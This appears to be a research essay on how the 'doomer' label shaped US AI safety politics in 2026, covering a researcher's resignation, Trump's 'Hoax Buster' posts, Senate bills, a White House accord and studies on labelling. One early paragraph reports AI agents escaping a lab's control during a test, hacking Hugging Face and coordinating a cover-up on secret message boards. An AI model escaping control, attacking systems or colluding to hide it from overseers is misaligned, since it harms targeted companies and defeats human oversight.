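Coxon's argument was old, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people with more seniority and better credentials. Jan Leike made much the same complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, although he had spent only six weeks at Anthropic after nearly three years at OpenAI, according to Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*.

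Events over the summer had made the warning easier to believe. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, to investigate. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had planned the attack together, and then a cover-up, on secret message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had also escaped and hacked companies.

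Lichtenberg offers two other explanations. Most Americans had turned against new data centers earlier in the year, so Coxon's audience was ready to hear bad news about AI. People also find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, a process Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". Such a cascade can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

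His former colleagues' replies are better evidence of what people inside the company believed. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent, which makes him a doomer on the broadest definition.

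### What the companies and the senators wanted

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then echoed him, according to *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report in RTL Today.

People disagreed about how much the three men had asked for. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said they wanted a "pause". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, wrote that they had endorsed developing means of "pacing" frontier AI, which matches the title of Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". In a July letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Asking for such tools is milder than asking for a pause, because development could still move fast once the tools exist.

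But the request was still much larger than Amodei's in October 2025, when he was defending a law about published safety plans. The label "decel", for someone who wants progress deliberately slowed, described him poorly then but was arguably fair by September 2026.

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that a draft Senate bill would give AI developers a "duty of care", requiring them to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could try to block the release of certain models, with federal courts involved. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate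 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Apart from overriding the states, this bill resembles SB 1047, which required developers to take reasonable care and let California's attorney general ask a judge to stop them. In July 2024, Cruz had called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical" and objected even to voluntary standards. He was now negotiating an AI safety bill, probably this one, with Senator Amy Klobuchar. When the talks stalled later that month, he told Everett and Gold that he was "frustrated" and wanted to move forward.

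Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The version he unveiled on 23 September went further and would permanently ban superintelligence, so calling him a ban advocate is accurate. His bill gave opponents a real ban to attack. It also made it easier to distinguish a ban from a safety bill, because Congress now had examples of both.

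On 16 September a group of organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for a federal law with binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called the risks "catastrophic and plausibly existential" but didn't ask for a halt. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed it, and there is little reason to suspect Consumer Reports of wanting to ban AI. The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, also signed, so an opponent could cite the letter as proof that safety groups and ban advocates work together.

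### "I am the Hoax Buster"

On 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. The next day he wrote six posts about AI on Truth Social, his social network. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said he was now breaking the hoax that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into cities. He compared it to the investigation of his ties to Russia and to warnings about global warming. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

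Trump also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump.

The passages that AFP, Axios and The Next Web quoted from Trump's posts do not contain the word "doomer". The word came from Axios, where Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, wrote of Trump's campaign against "AI doomerism" under a headline about his "war on AI doomers". The three outlets quoted only parts of the posts, so Trump may have used the word elsewhere in them, but Axios would very likely have quoted him using it, since the word was in its headline.

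"Hoax" is a stronger accusation than "doomer" because a hoax requires somebody to be lying. Someone can call a person a doomer and still think that person is sincere, as Marc Andreessen did with his "Baptists".

Trump's argument also conflicts with the one his allies had used for three years. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Andreessen, Cruz and David Sacks had all argued that big AI companies ask for regulation because it protects them from competitors. On that account, the rules wouldn't bankrupt Amodei. If Trump was right that they would ruin the companies, then the companies weren't seeking regulatory capture, and he gave no other reason why they might want the rules. Their stated reasons may have been sincere.

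Trump wrote about regulation as though the only choices were none and enough to destroy the industry. His posts left out the possibility of a law that requires an audit and leaves the companies in business. They aren't conflation in the strict sense, because he didn't attack any particular bill or accuse its author of wanting a ban.

### The counter-campaign

Other critics had spoken out before Trump did. On 10 September, Stauffer asked on the conservative site Legal Insurrection whether Coxon's warning was a publicity stunt timed to help a push for new rules. Sacks had already blamed alarm about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu reported that he and his All-In co-hosts were now suggesting that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

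In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who had belonged to an organized ideological movement before joining OpenAI, and said the movement's network had helped him attract attention. Goertzel thought Coxon's fear was sincere and his technical ability real. He also repeated press accounts that Coxon had given up shares in the company by leaving two months before they vested, which makes it less likely that he left for publicity.

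If Goertzel is right, some reporters were wrong to present Coxon as an ordinary programmer who took a fresh look at his work one day and panicked, and readers should know that. But Coxon could have planned his announcement carefully and still been telling the truth, and Hubinger's agreement doesn't depend on who helped with the thread.

The Trump administration concentrated on effective altruism, which it attacked for promoting AI "doom", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern. The White House also reposted a Pentagon account's declaration in favor of "Americanism, not effective altruism".

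Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety groups to a "censorship industry" that, in its view, had grown up around social media. It complained that METR's chief executive had once advocated open borders. The paper opposed requiring AI companies to let in outside safety evaluators, a form of auditing that falls far short of a ban.

Some of the criticism was about policy. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that fear of superintelligence was leading to decisions that made AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argued that existing law, with some changes, could deal with any threats, and that lawmakers should regulate particular uses of AI. He presented Lina Khan, who had led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as an ally. Khan had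 written that AI companies have no exemption from existing law, but also that officials should pursue new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws". Lind therefore made her sound more satisfied with current law than she was.

### Counting the posts

Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was behind this criticism. On 25 September he wrote in the newsletter Model Republic that he had used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the case against AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", attempts to link AI safety to the "woke left", criticism of METR, and the argument that existing liability law could replace new regulation.

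Johnston found that each argument long predated Coxon's resignation and became much more frequent right after it. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to groups with a stake in the outcome, including the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, All-In and Leading the Future, the super PAC network that had campaigned against Alex Bores. He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, and a few critics on the left who thought talk of danger was industry hype.

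His method can show what these accounts posted and when, but not what share of all criticism came from the industry, because he chose accounts that were already promoting the criticism. To estimate that share, he would have needed something like a random sample of everyone who posted about AI regulation that month.

The timing is also weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by then, which gave anyone with an opinion about AI safety a reason to post that week. People who supported regulation presumably posted more too. Shared drafts or payments would be much stronger evidence. In some cases the connection isn't hidden, since a super PAC that opposes AI regulation can be expected to post against it.

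The count also doesn't measure how often people used the "doomer" label, because a post in the "doomer cult" category attacks effective altruism but needn't contain the word "doomer". The liability argument is an ordinary policy position, close to Lind's, and counting it with insults makes the campaign look nastier than it was.

Johnston thought the critics were trying to tie the idea that "AI should be regulated" to extremism and partisan politics, and that their accusation of a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He conceded that many well-funded groups were trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest deserves skepticism. This is fair, but showing that both sides had money and motives doesn't settle who was right about AI.

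None of the four lines of attack described above is an accusation of wanting a ban. The accusations of extremism, leftism and cult membership could still lead readers to infer that a safety bill's author wants one.

Johnston thought the campaign was working in many ways, and pointed to politicians and the White House repeating its arguments. But he also cited a finding by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that AI, the issue the campaign was trying to dismiss, had gained more importance with the public in a week than in the whole previous year.

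### "Doomerism" goes mainstream

"Doomer" works best as an insult when it describes a few odd people whom serious people ignore. The word became harder to use that way when Trump attacked Amodei, Altman and Musk, among others. All three run companies that build frontier models, so the "AI doomers" in Axios's headline included leaders of the industry that doomers supposedly wanted to destroy.

On the day of Trump's posts, Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) announced that "AI 'doomerism' is going mainstream". The group kept the word in quotation marks and didn't apply it to itself. Its director, Evan Greer, said that unregulated AI was an existential threat to human rights, "if not humanity itself". She also said nobody should trust the "self-interested billionaires" who ran the companies. New laws, she said, shouldn't undermine open-source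 models or entrench the largest players. She agreed with Andreessen on that last point and shared his suspicion of the "bootleggers" who stood to profit from regulation, but she still wanted strict rules.

Futrelle, writing in The Nation on the same day, turned the name-calling around by calling the other side "AI risk deniers". The phrase borrows from arguments about climate change, as "doomer" partly did, and has the same fault of treating a disagreement about how likely something is as a defect of character. He advised people to be afraid and to regulate aggressively, which again is not a ban.

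Reporters now also used "doomer" to describe an event or a mood. Lichtenberg's headline referred to an "AI doomer moment", but he did not call Cruz a doomer for finding the risk "scary as hell". In September, expressing fear of AI became respectable much faster than the word "doomer" did. A few people had long called themselves doomers, ruefully or as a joke, but neither Cruz nor Amodei had an obvious reason to start doing so.

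Some skeptics found it useful to distinguish AI safety from predictions of doom, which the label had conflated. On 23 November, the psychologist Steven Pinker published an essay in Quillette, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), presented in its subtitle as an explanation of "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". A critic who accepts that difference can reject predictions of extinction and still support a law that makes companies test their models.

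### The accord and the December deadlines

By 19 September Trump was promising an "AI Force" to watch over the industry. He wrote that the government would not "hinder or stifle" AI's growth but would also be "looking for BAD", using existing criminal and civil law. In early October he renamed it the "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026).

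On 29 September, the day the stalled Senate talks made the news, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, and that Trump ordered federal agencies to do the same. The accord's name therefore does not refer specifically to the kind of AI that Sanders wants to ban.

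Trump's later remarks were mixed. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). These statements are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary.

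The White House set deadlines for some AI safety measures on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

Much of this would have looked familiar to anyone who had followed the state bills.

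| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 and the RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Safety work inside the company | Tests, safeguards and a published safety plan | A published safety plan | A safety team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standard | No release at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Companies disclose how they manage risk, with no limit on it | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |
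| Legal force | Court orders, and fines of up to 10 percent of training compute costs, or 30 percent for later violations | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York | Voluntary |

SB 1047, which Brian Chau had called a response to the concerns of "Doomer billionaires", required outside auditing. Bores removed that requirement from the RAISE Act while trying to satisfy the industry, but his opponents still linked him to doomers. Then Trump, who still opposed robust regulation, got six companies to agree to outside auditing.

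The companies can still back out. Under SB 1047, an attorney general could have sued a company that skipped its audit, but a company that misses Trump's deadline only breaks a promise. The accord also covers only the companies that signed it, while the state laws apply to any developer above their thresholds. The organizations that wrote to the Senate in September had already objected that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow.

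Trump and the state legislators therefore disagree mainly about whether the government should be able to force companies to do these things. That disagreement is important, but it isn't about whether to stop AI. Sriram Krishnan's worry about how later officials might use SB 1047 would also apply to the minimum standards due in January if Congress made them binding. Supporting these duties doesn't show that someone wants to end AI development, whether the supporter is Scott Wiener in 2024 or Trump in 2026.

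## Did the label make bill authors look like ban advocates?

The label could make safety bill authors look like ban advocates only if critics linked them to a ban and the critics' audience believed it. The table lists ten prominent attacks on people who warned about AI or wanted it regulated.

| Speaker and date | Target | "Doomer" used? | Policy at issue | Ban attributed to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
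| Marc Andreessen, June 2023 | Supporters of AI regulation, including paid safety researchers | Yes | Regulation in general | Yes, along with airstrikes |
| Brian Chau, 2024 | The Center for AI Safety | Yes ("doomersayer") | SB 1047 | No, but he wrote that the bill was meant to harm AI research |
| Ted Cruz, July 2024 | Companies and officials behind federal AI bills | No | Mostly voluntary standards and research | No, he alleged regulatory capture |
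| Martin Casado, August 2024 | SB 1047's backers | Yes | SB 1047 | No |
| Dean Ball, August 2024 | Scott Wiener and the bill's sponsors | Yes | SB 1047 | Not to Wiener, but he said a sponsor had proposed a de facto ban on large open-source models |
| Landau-Taylor, early 2025 | A coalition of AI safety groups | Yes | Regulation in general | Yes, he wrote that most of them would like a halt |
| JD Vance, February 2025 | Large companies that ask for safety rules | No | Regulation in general | No |
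| David Sacks, August 2025 | Unnamed people who had predicted a rapid takeoff | Yes | None | No |
| Josh Vlasto, January 2026 | Alex Bores and his supporters | Yes | State AI laws | No |
| Donald Trump, September 2026 | People who want AI slowed down | Not in the passages the press quoted | Regulation in general | No, he wrote of rules that would bankrupt the industry |

Five of the ten speakers attacked particular bills or their authors, and none of the five said that an author wanted a ban, though Chau and Ball came closest. Andreessen and Landau-Taylor, the two who clearly described their targets as wanting a ban, were writing about a whole movement. So no speaker in the table strictly conflated bill authors with ban advocates, though a reader could do so by combining Andreessen's description of the movement with Casado's description of the bill. The investors at Y Combinator called part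 of SB 1047 a "de facto ban" on open-source development, but they were arguing from the bill's text.

These are public statements by famous people, and several of the attacks became famous because they contained the word "doomer". The seven-out-of-ten figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often critics of AI regulation use the word. Lobbyists may also say things to a legislator in private that they would never publish.

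Less prominent writers used the word in other ways. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, attacked a moratorium that he said would need a worldwide police state to inspect every data center. Some people do want a moratorium with inspections, so it is a fair target, but he attributed it to "AI doomers" without exception. Skeptics of AI hype use the word too. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complained that doomers had sped AI up when they wanted to slow it down. Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink* listed doomers as one of four camps, alongside accelerationists, cheerleaders and skeptics like the writer, who worries about harms AI is already doing. Someone in the skeptics' camp might well support a safety bill.

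### What lawmakers gave as reasons

No official who opposed these bills seems to have cited the label, or a suspected plan to stop AI, as a reason. Newsom's veto message was about SB 1047's scope and evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren came closer when she said the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks", but a bill can focus on such risks without banning anything.

This silence is only weak evidence, because politicians don't always give their real reasons. A legislator who privately thought Wiener was a fanatic would probably still talk about innovation in public, since that sounds better and doesn't insult a colleague. The votes are more informative, because large majorities in the California and New York legislatures passed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and legislators were unlikely to vote for a bill they believed would ban AI.

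In September 2026, Congress had both a proposed ban on superintelligence and milder AI proposals before it. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who said Congress should "act with urgency". Senator Bernie Sanders then unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

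The bipartisan talks stalled within a week of Sanders's announcement. The timing is weak evidence that his ban bill hurt the milder one by association, because the midterm election was weeks away and the negotiators hadn't agreed on a text. Cruz had spent 2024 attacking much weaker proposals, but neither that record nor Sanders's bill kept him out of the talks.

Lawmakers also faced a different kind of mockery that month. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic might explain the calls for a slowdown better than safety did. "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" the magazine asked. On the right, Stauffer had raised the possibility of a publicity stunt. Such attacks make a legislator look gullible, which may be as damaging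 as looking like a secret radical.

### What polls can show

Baeza Garcia reported in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (July 2026) that strong majorities in both parties wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and a government-designed test for developers. Testing evidently remained popular after three years of jokes about doomers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023, also reviewed earlier public polls and found that most people favored regulation.

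A single poll can't rule out that support might have been higher without the jokes. These polls also measure opinions of a policy, so they can't show whether people mistake Wiener or Bores for a ban advocate. A pollster would have to ask people what they think either man ultimately wants, and most voters would have no idea who he is.

Polls on a pause or ban would be just as hard to interpret. If voters like the idea of a pause, being mistaken for a ban advocate might not hurt a bill's author with them, though it could still lose the author donations or a colleague's vote. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) sensibly treats support for "soft" and "strong" AI governance as separate questions, since a person can want one without the other.

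### Experiments with labels

The closest thing to a test of conflation is a set of experiments about the Augusta National Golf Club, which didn't admit women. Live Science's *'Radical' Label Is Political Kryptonite* describes the experiments, which were run by the political scientist Thomas Nelson and two colleagues. Participants read one of three versions of an essay arguing that the Masters Tournament should move unless the club changed its policy. One version attributed the proposal to "citizens", another to "feminists", and the third to "radical feminists" and "extremists" who also wanted to abolish separate locker rooms for men and women.

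People who read the last version were less likely to support moving the tournament or admitting women. In a second experiment, participants ranked the values at stake:

| Value ranked highest | After the "citizens" version | After the "radical feminists" version |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity for men and women | 42% | 32% |
| Freedom of private groups to set their own rules | 41% | 52% |

This closely resembles conflation, because the essay also attributed a more extreme demand to the people behind a modest proposal. Because the essay combined the insult with the locker-room demand, the experiment can't separate their effects. Casado used the insult without the extra demand when he spoke of a "Doomer line". Nelson's readers also never heard the feminists respond, whereas Wiener answered the charge publicly and reporters quoted him.

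Other labels have had much less effect. Ozer, Sullivan and Van (2021) studied the word "socialist" in *Viewed from Different Engels?*, starting with a survey of 800 Americans in 2019. People had strong feelings about the word, but calling popular welfare policies socialist did little to reduce support for them. Supporters of socialism tended to credit it with policies they liked, while opponents tended to deny that the same policies were socialist.

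AI bills fall between these two cases. Americans have lived with Social Security for decades, so they learn little about it from an adjective. Few people have heard of SB 53, so a description of its backers might matter more, as it did for the golf proposal. But a legislator can explain a testing requirement in one sentence, and most people seem to like it.

An insult can also hurt the people it describes more than their cause. In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) had 1,907 people in Britain earn small sums by counting zeros, read either a neutral or a hostile report about climate activists, and then decide how much to give to a climate charity. People gave 22.9 percent of their earnings after the neutral report and 20.2 percent after the hostile one, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.052). The hostile wording more clearly affected how people judged the activists'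 conduct, lowering its acceptability rating from about 52 to 47 out of 100.

*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* found in its first experiment that participants rated activist scientists as slightly less competent than other scientists, but agreed with their comments just as much. In the second experiment, disruptive activism also made scientists' findings less credible. Insults to a safety bill's sponsors might therefore not reduce support for the bill at first, but legislators may discount the sponsors' expert testimony when the bill depends on it.

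### A British case of guilt by association

Dismissive labels have a long history in arguments about climate. *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press* describes how, around 1990, skeptics attacked climate scientists' forecasts as "alarmist" and "doomsday" predictions. The study covers what newspapers printed, so it doesn't show how many readers the words persuaded.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) has evidence on both wording and opinion. Just Stop Oil was a small British group that blocked roads and disrupted sports events to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Over two years, 1,353 newspaper articles mentioned the group and used the word "eco-zealots". The Labour Party also opposed new licences, and in 2023 a Conservative minister, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political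 wing of Just Stop Oil".

In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. Berglund and his colleagues think the government's arguments, especially about depending less on Russian energy, were the more likely cause of the shift. Most of the change was among Conservative voters, and it had reversed by February 2025. Labour, by then in government, kept its policy on licences.

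Shapps's remark resembles the attacks on Wiener, but he was using Just Stop Oil's unpopular methods to discredit a position on licences that the group shared with Labour. Opponents who tie Wiener to ban advocates are trying to discredit him with what those advocates want. They might find this hard, because people often don't know what a notorious group wants. In a survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

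Naming the protest group seemed to affect support for punishment. In a 2023 survey, 29 percent supported prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest. In a 2024 survey, a majority welcomed the actual sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists. The comparison is rough because the questions and years differed, but it suggests that attaching a disliked group to a policy question can change people's answers.

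### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Real ban advocates might help a safety bill by making it look moderate. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative if the radicals make the moderates look worse.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, some participants read about an animal rights group that wanted better conditions on farms, and others read that the group wanted to end all use of animals. The researchers separately varied the group's methods, which were either peaceful marches or tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks in blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

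In the first experiment, radical methods raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. In the second, about climate groups, they raised it from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

That last result is the most relevant to AI. The people who want AI stopped mostly publish letters, books and draft treaties, so they have radical aims and ordinary methods. If the finding carries over, they neither make Wiener look reasonable nor drag him down. (Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes are harder to place, since a reader might react as though an activist had endorsed violence.)

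Simpson and colleagues caution that their participants knew they were reading about two separate groups. If a movement's opponents persuade the public that the groups are really one, the benefit to the moderates could shrink or turn into harm. Sacks lumped groups together in much the same way when he spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The experiments didn't test whether this tactic works.

Later studies disagree about how radical protest affects support for moderate groups and the wider movement. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that British support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent around a wave of Just Stop Oil protests. The fund pays for such protests, and the before-and-after comparison may reflect other events that week. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment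 with 8,001 people in France, found no benefit to a moderate group, and support for climate policies fell as the tactics grew more extreme. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics damaged the activists' image but not support for the wider movement.

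Some of the disagreement may come from politics. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to rate 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. For every ten recent articles about the radical group Last Generation, the odds of a more favorable comment about the moderate Fridays for Future rose by 7 percent at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5 percent at right-leaning ones. The moderates made no lasting gain with either group of commenters. American opinion on AI doesn't divide as clearly between left and right. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, for example, sponsored a bill together. It's therefore hard to predict which Americans would react like the right-leaning German commenters.

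People can also accept a policy while rejecting the identity that goes with it. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that reading about disruptive protests raised support for environmental policies by 3 percent but lowered the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists by 5 percent. Voters might similarly support audits of AI companies but hate being called doomers.

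### Talking about extinction

A bill's author might try to avoid the label by never mentioning extinction. One common argument for leaving it out is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Separate groups read headlines about AI as an existential threat, its present harms, or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

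The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely. So a senator who mentions extinction probably doesn't make voters worry less about deepfakes. The experiments weren't designed to test whether voters would see that senator as an extremist.

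A longer argument had a bigger effect at a Harvard book talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who attend a talk on AI risk are unusually willing to be persuaded, and an audience that starts at 50 percent is very different from a legislature. Still, the result shows that some people will listen to a doomer's argument at length and move toward it.

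### What advocates noticed

People called doomers complain about the word less than one might expect. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an article for MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with 20 people who study AI safety or advocate for it. Many of the people it calls doomers would prefer to be called safety advocates. Some wanted to correct the belief that their case depends on artificial general intelligence being very close, and Stuart Russell said it "isn't about imminence". That misunderstanding is different from mistaking bill authors for ban advocates.

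The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said "AI policy seems to be getting worse" and called posts by Sacks and Sriram Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". Sacks's post used the word "doomer". The line quoted from Krishnan didn't use the word but made a similar point, calling the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction". Kokotajlo objected to both posts, so the claim probably bothered him more than the label.

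Jason Green-Lowe's account of lobbying for the Center for AI Policy bears more directly on whether people confused regulation with a ban. Congressional aides wouldn't discuss a moratorium with his staff but invited them back to talk about audits. The aides could tell the two proposals apart even when they came from the same lobbyists with the same beliefs about extinction. But the aides who agreed to meet him were probably more open-minded than those who didn't, and nobody knows how many refused because they had heard he was a doomer.

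Wiener responded to the "doomer" label in his letter to Lofgren, which suggests he expected it to influence somebody, but Bores's campaign treated it as a joke.

### Other reasons the bills failed or shrank

The changes to SB 1047 mostly addressed specific objections, such as those about open-source models and the state budget. If legislators had mainly feared a disguised ban, these changes would have been an odd response, because the final text still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

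Cost and lobbying explain much of what happened to the RAISE Act. Dropping outside audits and cutting the maximum penalties wouldn't make much sense as a response to fear of a ban, since a company can pay for an audit or a fine and keep building AI.

Many opponents also thought that Congress, not the states, should regulate AI. Lofgren made this argument against SB 1047, and Leading the Future made it against the RAISE Act. That can't be why Cruz opposed federal bills in 2024, but he objected to those as regulatory capture.

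These explanations can account for the outcomes without the label, but they don't prove that it had no effect. A legislator who already distrusted a bill's sponsors might have found complaints about cost more convincing, and a lobbyist could have mentioned doomers and compliance costs in the same meeting. But anyone who claims that the label defeated a bill needs an example of a vote it changed, and nobody seems to have produced one.

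### An experiment that would settle more

No published study seems to have tested the word "doomer" itself. A good experiment would give a representative sample of Americans the same accurate summary of a bill like SB 53 and change only the description of its backers:

- "AI safety advocates"
- "AI doomers"
- "AI safety advocates, some of whom want to halt AI development"
- "AI doomers, some of whom want to halt AI development"

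This would separate the insult from the extra demand, which Nelson's golf essay combined. Participants would then say whether the bill bans AI development, what they think its author ultimately wants, and whether they support it. The question about the author would measure whether participants mistake the author for a ban advocate, and the question about support would measure whether that mistake reduces support for the bill. It might not, because people could wrongly think the author wants a ban and like the bill better for it.

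The researchers would need about 1,560 people for each version, or roughly 6,250 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 45 percent between any two versions at the usual 5 percent significance level. They should ask participants again a few weeks later, since the German study found that such effects fade. Half the participants could also read a short reply from the bill's author explaining that the bill would let companies keep building AI, because the author would be able to respond in a real campaign.

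Even then, legislators rather than the public decide most bills. Researchers have surveyed local officials about AI before and could run a smaller version with state legislators and their staff, who are more likely than voters to have heard the word "doomer" and to know the people it describes.
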